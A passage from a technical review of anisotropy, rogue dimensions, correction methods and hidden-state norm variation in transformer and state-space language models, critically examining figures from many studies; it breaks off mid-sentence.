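Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared transformers with state-space models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory that the model updates at each token. They collected about 500,000 hidden states per layer from the residual streams of two transformers (Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B) and two state-space models (Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B). In the transformers, a single principal direction dominated the variance. The state-space models spread the variance much more evenly across directions and had a higher effective rank in all but the final layers.

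Jamba2 alternates between attention and Mamba layers, so the two can be compared within one model. The first component's share of the variance jumped after each attention layer and declined steadily over the Mamba layers that followed. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz write that IsoScore also rose after attention layers. This is probably a mistake, because a higher IsoScore would mean more even variance, the opposite of their conclusion.

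They measured one long axis of variation in the transformers, though they describe the geometry as cone-like. The stretched cloud also has a long axis, and its mean cosine is zero. This is one way Pythia could be isotropic by mean cosine and anisotropic by variance. Another is that the final LayerNorm changes the geometry of the last layer, while the dominant component appears in earlier layers.

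*Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.9999 for Mamba-130M's recurrent states, read at the end of each sentence. These states are the memory that the model carries from one token to the next, and they are separate from the residual stream. The result is not directly comparable with the finding that Mamba is the more isotropic architecture, because Ben-Artzy and Schwartz did not examine recurrent states. When Wagh and Singh instead averaged Mamba's ordinary token outputs over each sentence, the mean cosine was 0.453.

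The gap between 0.9999 and 0.453 nearly disappears on a larger dataset. The lower figure comes from ten sentences on unrelated topics. On 1,500 sentence pairs from STS-B, a similarity benchmark, the same averaged outputs had a mean cosine of 0.9966, compared with 0.9992 for the recurrent states. STS-B pairs sentences on related topics, which raises the cosine, but the increase from 0.45 to almost 1 seems too large for that alone to explain.

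Averaging over tokens also makes any cone look narrower, because the deviations partly cancel while the offset stays. If single tokens have a mean cosine of 0.6 and their deviations are independent, averages of 20 tokens have a mean cosine of about 0.97. Sentence-level figures therefore can't replace token-level ones.

States with a mean cosine this close to 1 can still carry usable information. Wagh and Singh trained a classifier on the recurrent states to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It gave the same answer for all 1,043 validation sentences, which they attribute to the nearly constant input. But in a single run on SST-2, a sentiment task with two classes of roughly equal size, a classifier on the same kind of states reached 79% accuracy, so those states must have differed in ways related to sentiment.

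### Input embeddings of six recent models

Another 2026 comparison covers newer and larger models, but it concerns token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up before its first layer. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the embedding tables of six open models:

| Model | Mean cosine | Norm of the mean embedding |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
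| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Shravan concludes that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has about 60 times more anisotropy than the next model, excluding the very small SmolLM2. That figure is the ratio of the norms of the two models' mean embeddings, 21.99 and 0.35. The norm of a mean vector depends on the lengths of the vectors being averaged, so multiplying every embedding by 60 would raise it 60-fold without changing the angles between them.

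GPT-OSS-120B has an unremarkable mean cosine, but its embeddings have unusually large norms. If its embeddings all have similar norms, a mean vector of length 22 and a mean cosine of 0.05 imply a typical norm of nearly 100, about a hundred times that of Llama-3.2-1B. Its cone has an angle of about 77 degrees, which is close to no cone at all. SmolLM2 has the narrowest cone of the six models, at about 48 degrees. These numbers don't measure how the hidden states in later layers are arranged. In the models Ethayarajh studied, almost all later layers were more anisotropic than the input.

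### How few coordinates carry the mean cosine

A shared offset can be spread over all coordinates or concentrated in a few. The mean cosine can show which, because it is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{d} C_i, \qquad C_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_i\,h_i'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}\right] = \bar u_i^{\,2}.$$

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, computed these terms from 500,000 random token pairs in English Wikipedia. They tested GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a BERT variant), and XLNet, all with 12 layers and 768 coordinates, along with two older sets of word vectors. They called the few coordinates that dominated the sum "rogue dimensions". The last column of the table gives the share of variation in cosine similarity that remains predictable after removing the top three coordinates.

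| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | Variation still explained without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 0.275 | 0.809 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 0.763 | 0.972 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 0.884 | 0.889 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 0.663 | 0.945 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.150 |
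| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 0.031 | 0.077 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.296 | 0.954 |

If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would account for about 0.13% of the mean cosine. In GPT-2's last layer, three of them accounted for 97%, and in layer 11 of XLNet a single one accounted for 99.6%. The raw values are also uneven. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.08.

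Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is not a global property of the space, but their figures suggest a slightly weaker claim. In GPT-2's last layer, the top three coordinates contribute about 0.86 to the mean cosine, so they hold at least 86% of the average squared length of the unit vectors. The other 765 coordinates hold at most 14% and contribute 0.025. If the split is similar for most tokens, the mean cosine within those 765 coordinates is at least roughly 0.025/0.14, or 0.18. So a modest offset probably remains after removing these three rogue dimensions, though it is far smaller than the one behind the original mean cosine of 0.885.

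A rogue dimension with a large but constant value would push all the cosines towards 1 and leave their ranking much the same. One that varies a lot between tokens is worse for comparisons, because it determines which tokens look alike. To distinguish the two cases, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinates and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In layer 11 of BERT, with one coordinate removed, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% with one coordinate removed, but only 23% with three removed. In the input layers, removing coordinates changed little.

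The values of these coordinates depended strongly on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the mean cosine similarity between first tokens was above 0.99. Between all other tokens it was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa, so these tokens also share a large component, though their directions vary much more.

Coordinates that dominate cosine similarity can have little effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. Zeroing the rogue dimensions in the last layer had almost no effect in GPT-2 and XLNet. In BERT, the mismatch between a coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was less pronounced. They didn't test the early and middle layers, where many later sublayers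 can still use a coordinate.

### What centring and standardising change

The simplest correction, subtracting the mean vector, predates the work on transformers. Mu and Viswanath found that in several sets of static word vectors, the norm of the mean vector was between about a sixth and a half of the average norm. For Word2Vec, the mean vector had a norm of 0.69 and the average norm was 2.04. If the individual vectors have similar norms, these values imply a mean cosine of about 0.11, close to the 0.13 that Timkey and van Schijndel measured.

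After centring, about ten of the 300 dimensions still had far more variance than the rest, so Mu and Viswanath also removed the top principal components, roughly one for every hundred dimensions. This procedure, called all-but-the-top, raised their partition-function score from 0.7 to 0.95 for Word2Vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe. A word's position along the top two removed directions largely reflected how often it occurs.

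Centring brings the mean cosine close to zero whether or not the variance is spread evenly, so a low value afterwards doesn't show that it is. For example, Timkey and van Schijndel found that in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, one to three coordinates with very high variance still determined which tokens looked similar after centring.

Standardising also deals with the variance of single coordinates. For each coordinate, it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

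$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the corrected cosines agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. They used 4,577 word pairs from four datasets and represented each word by its average hidden state across 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising worked best and improved agreement in all but BERT's early layers. Centring alone helped in most models, though not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. All-but-the-top with seven components generally helped, but agreement remained poor in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

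Before the correction, cosine similarities in the last layers hardly matched human judgements, which had led some researchers to think that word meaning fades there. After the correction, similarities in the later layers matched human judgements about as well as those in the middle layers, or better. The later layers had contained the information, but a few large coordinates had obscured it in the cosine similarities.

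Standardising rescales each coordinate separately, so it works well when a single coordinate causes the anisotropy. If a dominant direction is spread over hundreds of coordinates, each has only moderate variance, and the direction can remain dominant after standardising. Removing principal components addresses that case, but it requires choosing how many to remove.

### Isotropy within clusters

Subtracting a single mean vector may also be the wrong correction. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces in the hidden states of several models, and argued that the hidden states are isotropic within these structures. On this account, much of the average similarity comes from where the clusters lie, and the tokens within a cluster spread out in all directions around its centre.

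How well this holds depends on the model and the measure. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) clustered hidden states, centred each cluster, and measured isotropy with a score not based on cosine. BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic, but GPT-2 remained far from it, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. The paper suggests the results differ because Cai and colleagues used cosine similarity. That seems plausible, because the mean cosine of a centred cluster would not reflect GPT-2's high-variance coordinates.

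The same paper found that clusters do not always share their dominant directions. A single global correction can therefore remove a direction that matters in some clusters and miss the one that dominates another. This is a reason to correct each cluster separately when the clusters are distinct, although doing so requires choosing the cluster boundaries.

Clusters also limit how isotropic the whole set can be. Mickus and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that strict isotropy, as IsoScore measures it, requires the absence of clusters and therefore conflicts with separating classes linearly. The earlier example of 1,536 tight clusters shows that this isn't true in general, but the conflict does arise when there are fewer clusters than dimensions. A hundred very tight clusters span at most 99 directions, so in 768 dimensions their IsoScore can't exceed about 0.13.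 A low score may therefore reflect useful groupings, such as parts of speech, rather than wasted space.

### What "narrow cone" can fairly mean

Most hidden states in a layer have a large component in common, which accounts for about 60% of the squared norm in the middle layers of GPT-2. In that sense they form a narrow cone, but the phrase is misleading if it suggests that the states hardly differ or that their similarity comes evenly from all coordinates. In the four models that Timkey and van Schijndel examined, the cone was mostly a shared offset concentrated in one to three coordinates, some of which also varied strongly from token to token.

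The variation around the offset is informative. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained linear probes to recover facts, such as a person's occupation or a country's capital, from hidden states. When they removed the top principal components first, accuracy declined about as much in transformers as in state-space models. So the dominant direction in transformers contained no special share of this information, even though it accounted for much of the variance. Tokens also had very similar near neighbours in the two architectures, despite the large differences in overall geometry.

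This picture is less certain for current large models. The coordinate-by-coordinate breakdown comes from 12-layer models from 2018 and 2019, the 2026 comparison measured variance but not the offset, and the figures for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3 are for input embeddings. For a new model, the safest starting point is to report the norm of the mean hidden state relative to the average norm, the largest contributions of single coordinates, and the spread of variance after centring, with first tokens kept separate.

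## What causes anisotropy, and does removing it help?

Researchers have attributed anisotropy to the loss on rare tokens, self-attention, choices of architecture and training, or the structure of language. Several of these explanations could be true at once, because some concern token embeddings and others concern hidden states in later layers. Some of the proposed causes would produce a shared offset, and others uneven variance.

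### The loss on rare tokens

The oldest explanation, from Gao and colleagues (2019) and Biś and colleagues (2021), starts with the way a language model learns to predict the next token. The model has an output embedding $e_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and gives that token the score $e_i \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. If the token that actually comes next is $t$, the loss is $-\log p_t$, and its gradient is

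$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = (p_i - \delta_{it})\,h,$$

where $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the true token and 0 for all others. Training moves each embedding against its gradient. The true token's embedding therefore moves towards $h$, and every other embedding moves away from $h$ in proportion to its probability.

A rare token is almost never the correct next token, so nearly all of its updates push its embedding away from some hidden state. If the hidden states share a mean vector $m$, these pushes add up, and the embeddings of rare tokens drift together in the direction of $-m$. Biś and colleagues called this the common enemy effect. The drift helps prediction because the score of a token with embedding $e_i$ contains the term $e_i \cdot m$, which is the same in all contexts, so pointing away from $m$ lowers a rare token's score everywhere.

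Many models use one table for both input and output embeddings (weight tying), so the drift also shifts the vectors that enter their first layer. Biś and colleagues found that the embeddings are almost perfectly isotropic once their mean is subtracted, which is consistent with the embeddings drifting in a common direction.

This explanation is partly circular. If hidden states pointed equally in all directions, the pushes would largely cancel, so the embeddings can drift far only if the hidden states already share a component. The output embeddings don't supply that component, because any vector common to all of them cancels out of the gradient for the final hidden state, $\sum_i p_i e_i - e_t$.

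Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out another gap, which is that the gradients of all the output embeddings sum to zero. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is the true one. With a step size of 1, the embeddings move by $+0.3h$, $-0.2h$ and $-0.1h$, so their mean doesn't change. The gradients sum to zero because the output loss doesn't depend on a shared offset. Adding the same vector $c$ to every output embedding adds $c \cdot h$ to every score, which doesn't change the softmax output.

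### Adam's unequal steps

The mean can still move if the optimiser takes larger steps for some tokens than for others. Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, does this by dividing each update by the square root of the second moment, a running average of past squared gradients. Suppose the three tokens make up 81%, 16% and 3% of the text and their second moments are proportional to these shares. Up to a common factor, Adam divides the updates by 0.90, 0.40 and 0.17, which gives $+0.33h$, $-0.50h$ and $-0.58h$. The sum is now about $-0.74h$, so the mean embedding moves away from the hidden state.

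Evidence supports the assumption that second moments are proportional to token frequency. A token's squared gradient contains the factor $(1-p_i)^2$ when it is the true token and $p_i^2$ when it is not. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's models, the average of the first factor barely depended on the token's frequency, while the average of the second was roughly proportional to it. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur makes the total roughly proportional to frequency, provided that the size of $h$ does not depend on the token. Second moments measured directly during training fitted a proportional relationship with an average $R^2$ of 0.85. For the same gradient, a token 10,000 times rarer than another therefore gets an update about 100 times as large.

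Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk then changed the suspected cause. Their variant of Adam, Coupled Adam, replaces each token embedding's second moment with the average over the vocabulary and trains the rest of the model as usual. The table gives three of their comparisons.

| Model and training data | Optimiser | Norm of mean embedding / mean norm | Test loss | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
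| 125M parameters, 20B tokens | Adam | 0.82 | 3.03 | 0.346 |
| 125M parameters, 20B tokens | Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 2.97 | 0.350 |
| 2.6B parameters, 52B tokens | Adam | 0.40 | 2.257 | 0.451 |
| 2.6B parameters, 52B tokens | Coupled Adam | 0.06 | 2.273 | 0.441 |
| 2.6B parameters, 210B tokens | Adam | 0.41 | 2.131 | 0.490 |
| 2.6B parameters, 210B tokens | Coupled Adam | 0.14 | 2.129 | 0.492 |

This is the best causal evidence for any of the explanations, because one change to the optimiser removed most of the offset. The evidence covers only token embeddings, since Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk did not measure hidden states. Some offset remained in the larger models, and it grew with the amount of data. They suspect that weight tying caused the remaining offset, because their derivation ignores the gradients that reach a tied embedding table through the input, but they did not test this.

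The evidence that removing the offset improves the model is much weaker. The 2.6B model got slightly worse with 52 billion tokens and very slightly better with 210 billion, and each result comes from a single run. Coupled Adam also changes how fast the model learns rare tokens, so a lower loss may not come from removing the offset. Two experiments on the 125M model suggest that it doesn't. Training the embeddings with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) left an even smaller offset, but the loss after 20 billion tokens was 3.00, against 2.97 for Coupled Adam. And when Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk varied the scale of Coupled Adam's steps, the partition-function isotropy score fell from 0.97 to 0.01 while the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99.

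The score of 0.01 is misleading, though, because the embeddings in that run had become much longer, which lowers the partition-function score. The mean embedding's norm was only 6% of the average norm.

### Self-attention

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* finds high mean cosines even in models that read and predict single bytes or characters. Because their vocabularies are tiny, these models should be nearly isotropic if rare tokens were the only cause of anisotropy. The paper also reports a mean cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer of three speech transformers. Of four image transformers, two had some clearly anisotropic layers, ViT had low values throughout, and MiT looked isotropic. Most convolutional image networks, which do not rely on self-attention in the same way, were isotropic.

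The paper also tests whether a layer's mean cosine correlates with the norm of its mean vector, and finds no significant correlation in GPT-2 and some speech models. Anisotropy in these models still involves a common drift, in the sense of a shared component of the directions. As shown earlier, the mean cosine equals the squared length of the average unit vector, so it can be high only if the directions share a component. The norm of the raw mean also depends on the lengths of the hidden states, which vary between layers and can hide the relationship.

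The proposed cause of anisotropy is that attention needs to be sharp. An attention head computes a query $q_i$ and a key $k_i$ for each token $i$. Softmax turns the scores $q_i \cdot k_j$ into weights that determine how much each token $j$ contributes to the head's output for token $i$. Attention is sharp when a few of these weights are large. In an untrained BERT block, adding the same vector to all inputs pushed the scores away from zero and made attention sharper, though the effect was small when the added vector was short. The block's outputs also had a slightly higher mean cosine than its inputs, whatever the length of the added vector.

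Splitting queries and keys into their means and deviations shows how this works:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \bar q \cdot \bar k + \delta q_i \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot \delta k_j + \delta q_i \cdot \delta k_j.$$

The first two terms are the same for every $j$, so they don't affect the softmax. Through the third term, a large mean query $\bar q$ magnifies the differences between keys along its direction, so all tokens attend more strongly to the same few keys. A shared offset can therefore sharpen attention, but only in roughly the same way for every token.

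The experiment's result may not hold for newer models. BERT does not rescale the hidden state just before attention, so a longer shared vector makes the mean query longer. Pre-norm models rescale it first, so once the shared vector dominates the hidden state, making that vector longer barely changes the length of the mean query and shrinks the differences between keys.

The paper tracks queries and keys across the training checkpoints of one MultiBERT model, a re-trained BERT. The mean query and mean key became aligned during training, pointing in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last ones. Attention became sharper in all layers at the same time. The paper links the two changes because aligned means produce larger scores. But by the decomposition above, the product of the two means cancels in softmax, so their alignment can't sharpen attention. Since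 the changes happened together, their timing also doesn't show whether sharp attention causes the drift or the drift causes sharp attention.

Jamba2 provides more direct evidence, because the first component's share of the variance jumps after each of its attention layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz take this as a strong sign that attention is the main cause, which it is for the dominant directions of variance in that model. For the shared offset, "inherent to self-attention" is too strong, because Ethayarajh found raised mean cosines above the input layer of ELMo, which has no self-attention, and MiT appears isotropic even though it uses self-attention.

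### The final LayerNorm and other choices

The large Pythia models are another exception. Machina and Mercer argue that training optimises the final LayerNorm in these models for isotropy. They also found that anisotropic models don't develop as earlier theories predicted.

LayerNorm's last step can remove the mean of the hidden states, because it multiplies them elementwise by a learned gain $g$ and adds a vector $b$. If the rescaled hidden states have mean $m'$ before this step, their mean afterward is $g \odot m' + b$, which is zero when $b = -g \odot m'$. A small gain can also shrink a rogue dimension. Neither change affects the earlier layers, so one direction can still dominate the variance there, as it does in Pythia-1.4B.

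Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk cite the same work but attribute its result to the absence of weight tying, since Pythia has separate input and output embedding tables. Both explanations could be true. To separate their effects, someone would have to train the same model with and without tying and measure its anisotropy before and after the final LayerNorm.

Ordinary training settings also matter. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger batches consistently raised effective rank, while lowering weight decay, a penalty on large weights, substantially reduced it. Neither change reliably affected performance. In Pythia-1.4B, the nearest neighbours of tokens settled within about 4% of training, whereas Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that IsoScore and the first component's share took about 25%. A model can thus learn which tokens belong together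 well before its overall geometry settles. At least some of the anisotropy therefore depends on a model's design and training, which counts against the idea that every transformer must end up with the same amount.

### The structure of language

Bernas and colleagues look for a cause of anisotropy in language itself. Earlier studies used a linear map to recover distances in grammatical trees from hidden states, which suggests that syntax occupies prominent directions. Bernas and colleagues argue that this favours a flat, low-dimensional organisation of hidden states, which training then amplifies.

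Their theory assumes that the vectors in a small neighbourhood lie near a smooth curved surface with few dimensions. A displacement between two nearby points on the surface has a tangent part $v$, which runs along the surface, and a normal part $n$, which comes from its curvature. The normal part grows with the square of the tangent part. For example, moving from the bottom of the curve $y = x^2/2$ to the point at $x = 0.1$ gives a tangent part of 0.1 and a normal part of 0.005, so the tangent part is 20 times larger. At $x = 0.01$, it is 200 times larger.

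When a weight matrix takes such vectors as input, its gradient is built from products of those inputs and the error signals at its output. If a typical displacement has length $t$, the tangent part of this gradient is at most of order $t$ and the normal part at most of order $t^2$. Bernas and colleagues conclude that training mostly strengthens tangent directions. Later layers then depend more on those directions, which further increases the gradients along them. The effect should be greatest for frequent tokens, because the theory assumes that they stay close to their centres.

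The argument has a gap because both quantities are upper limits. The normal part could have a small upper limit and still be larger than the tangent part, which could be tiny if the error signals cancel. The derivation also isn't specific to syntax and would apply to any data near a gently curved surface. Because it subtracts the mean at the start, it could explain uneven variance but not a shared offset.

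Bernas and colleagues first tested the assumption about frequent tokens by measuring how far each token's input embedding strayed from its average position across training checkpoints. In the decoders Pythia and SmolLM2, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with log-frequency, as expected. In two EuroBERT encoders, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1. Even the decoder result may have a simpler explanation: Adam takes larger steps for rare tokens, which would make them move more. The theory also relies on frequent tokens having shorter embeddings, and the optimiser clearly affects this related pattern. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's 125M model, the correlation between norm and frequency was −0.66 with Adam and +0.77 with Coupled Adam.

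The main test covered ten models. For chosen tokens and layers, Bernas and colleagues found the directions in which early hidden states varied most and used them as a stand-in for the tangent directions. They then built a gradient matrix

$$B = \sum_j \delta_j (x_j - \mu)^\top,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector a layer reads, $\mu$ is the average of the early vectors and $\delta_j$ is the error signal at the layer's output. They compared how much of $B$ lay in the stand-in directions and in an equal number of perpendicular ones. Early in training, the stand-in directions usually had at least several times as much gradient energy per dimension. In the middle layer of EuroBERT-610M the ratio was 21 early in training and 2.3 late. Removing the stand-in directions there raised the gradients' IsoScore\* by 24% early and by less than 2% late. In the last layers of two Pythia models, removing them late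 in training lowered the score slightly.

These results are weaker support than they seem because the test is partly circular. The matrix $B$ contains the hidden states. Even if the error signals were pure noise with mean zero, the expected energy of $B$ along a direction would be proportional to the variance of the hidden states along it, so directions chosen for their high variance would still have more energy. Shuffling the error signals between tokens and repeating the comparison would show how much of the effect is due to learning. The tests also don't vary syntax, so the claim that grammar is the source remains a conjecture.

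### Is anisotropy a defect?

Early work treated anisotropy as a defect to fix. Correcting hidden states after training helps when people compare them by cosine, as Timkey and van Schijndel showed for word similarity, but it can't add information. For example, a linear probe on centred states computes $W(h - \mu) + b$, which is the same as a probe on the original states with bias $b - W\mu$.

Making the model itself more isotropic has had less success. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) tested several methods in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models* and found no consistent improvement across models and tasks. They suggest that there is little left to gain because the vectors are already isotropic within clusters. In *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) found that anisotropy had only a limited effect on text clustering.

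Rudman and Eickhoff trained models with a penalty based on IsoScore\* that can raise or lower isotropy. According to Bernas and colleagues' summary, keeping or increasing anisotropy, rather than removing it, improved performance on downstream tasks in many settings. This may be because isotropy conflicts with separating classes, as Mickus and colleagues argue.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, by contrast, write that measures of isotropy correlate with how well language models perform. They cite *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). That paper uses "dispersion", which is one minus the mean cosine similarity between pairs of final-layer states, rather than IsoScore, the isotropy measure Ben-Artzy and Schwartz use.

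Most of the evidence also compares texts within a model rather than comparing models. Li and colleagues grouped 100,000 text segments by perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Segments that a model predicted well had more dispersed final states in Llama, Qwen, Mistral and other model families. The most natural reading is that confident predictions of different tokens require different final states, while uncertain predictions resemble one another. In that case, dispersion would be a sign of good prediction rather than its cause.

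A Llama model with 1 billion parameters also had higher dispersion on science questions it answered correctly (0.061) than on those it got wrong (0.040). But dispersion can't be used to rank models of different sizes. On correctly answered questions, it was 0.144 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.118 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The kind of text affects dispersion more than correctness or model size does. On a set of instructions, the smallest model's dispersion was about 0.7, more than ten times its value on the science questions.

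To compare models, Li and colleagues switched to the output embeddings. For mathematics, they added the average distance between digit tokens to the average distance between digits and ordinary words, and called the sum the dispersion gap. They write that it ranks all the Qwen models they tested by mathematical accuracy without a single error. Their detailed cosine figures don't bear this out:

| Model | Dispersion gap (cosine) | Accuracy on MATH |
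|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.26 | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.41 | 49.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.43 | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.18 | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.32 | 55.4% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.34 | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.22 | 55.6% |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 1.25 | 93.9% |

Among models of the same size, the more accurate ones have larger gaps. This pattern does not hold across sizes, where the most accurate model has a slightly smaller gap than the least accurate one. Over all eight models, the rank correlation between gap and accuracy is only about 0.15. Euclidean distance also gives the wrong order across sizes.

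For code, which model has the larger gap depends on how distance is measured. CodeLlama-7B solves far more programming problems than Llama2-7B and has a much larger Euclidean gap (4.70 against 2.94), but its cosine gap is slightly smaller (1.91 against 1.93). Euclidean distance increases when embeddings get longer, so the larger Euclidean gap may reflect norms more than directions. Li and colleagues also followed Olmo-7B through 30 checkpoints and found rank correlations of at least 0.90 between the gap and accuracy, but both could rise simply because training continues.

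Li and colleagues' interventions are more informative. They trained GPT-2 small from scratch with an extra loss that rewards dispersion. After 1,000 steps on Wikipedia text, this loss had lowered perplexity from 83.0 to 82.0 at the best learning rate and by about 3 points at the other two. An opposite loss that squeezed the states together raised it from 83.0 to 101.7. That increase doesn't show that the anisotropy a model develops on its own is harmful, because a strong penalty can damage a model by forcing it away from whatever geometry it would have learned. The gains from dispersion are small, come from a very early stage of training, and depend on choosing the strength of the extra loss by validation. Li and colleagues say that causality remains unsettled.

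The gains were larger when they trained on Wikipedia and Python code together and pushed only the two domains apart. On Wikipedia text, perplexity fell from 175.7 to 150.2 at the learning rate that gave the lowest perplexity. But pushing two groups of vectors apart puts more of the variance along the line between them, so dispersion goes up while IsoScore can go down. Li and colleagues' preference for dispersion is compatible with Rudman and Eickhoff's preference for a lower IsoScore\*, because a model can lose its shared offset and gain a few dominant directions at the same time.

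## How much do hidden-state norms vary?

Claims that norms concentrate usually rest on the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean:

$$CV = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)}}{\mathbb{E}[r]}, \qquad r = \lVert h \rVert.$$

If the norms in a layer average 50 with a standard deviation of 4, the coefficient of variation (CV) is 4/50, or 8%. Doubling every hidden state doesn't change the CV, so researchers can use it to compare models with very different typical norms. But the same model can have a CV of 7% or 479%, depending on which tokens are included.

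### Norms grow with depth

Norms are only comparable within a layer. In GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the norms of all tokens except the first grow by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or 4.9-fold in total. Even if all tokens within each layer had the same norm, pooling these 37 layers would give a coefficient of variation (CV) of 46%.

The residual stream is a running sum, so some growth in its norm is expected. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that if $L$ layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared norm of the sum is $L$, so its norm is about $\sqrt L$. A later layer can overwrite this sum only with an output of similar length, so layer outputs have to grow too. If each layer adds a perpendicular vector whose length is a fixed fraction $f$ of the current norm, the norm grows exponentially,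 by a factor of $\sqrt{1+f^2}$ per layer. Growth of 4.5% per layer requires $f \approx 0.3$.

The rate of norm growth differs between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth factors per layer of 1.077 for Gemma-2-2B and 1.326 for Qwen3-8B-Base, with total increases of 1.5-fold and 4.4-fold over the layers analysed. At Qwen's rate, a 4.4-fold increase takes about five layers, so the rate probably applies to only part of the network. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that norms often grow by several orders of magnitude from the input embeddings to the final layers.

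### Norms at three-quarters depth

The most detailed recent measurements come from Aparin and Gaintseva's *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026). They ran seven models on ten collections of text, including web pages, news, scientific papers, questions and code. For each model, they reported the CV at the layer 75% of the way through the network for three groups of tokens: the last token of each prompt, all prompt tokens, and the tokens the model generated in response. The table shows averages over the ten collections.

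| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |

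In the Llama and Qwen models, the norm of the last prompt token's hidden state varies little from one prompt to the next, though the amount depends on the text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the coefficient of variation was 5.2% on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, and 13.2% on CNN/DailyMail news articles. This may be because nearly all the questions end with a question mark, while news passages can end with many kinds of token, but nobody has tested this.

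Generated tokens vary somewhat more, with a CV of 11% to 21% in six of the seven models. The exception is the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Aparin and Gaintseva describe as less stable when it generates freely. If one generated token in 100 had a norm 11 times that of the others, this alone would produce a CV of about 90%, but a broader spread could too. In most of the instruction-tuned models, the average norm at a given layer also stays nearly constant from one generated token to the next.

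The CVs for all prompt tokens are so large that they can't describe an ordinary spread around an average. If the longest hidden state in a set is $k$ times as long as the shortest, the CV is at most

$$\frac{k-1}{2\sqrt{k}}.$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, a CV of 478.8% requires some hidden states to be at least 94 times as long as others at the same layer.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

The hidden states with very large norms mostly belong to the first token of the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, traced these norms to a few huge entries. They call an entry a massive activation if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. In one layer of Llama-2-7B, the four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2.

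These four values occupy only two coordinates, numbers 1415 and 2533, and belong to two tokens: the first token and the first full stop or line break. The ratio of 2,622 to 1,547 is almost the same as that of 802 to 477, which suggests that the first token has the two larger values and the delimiter the two smaller ones. In that case, the first token's norm is at least

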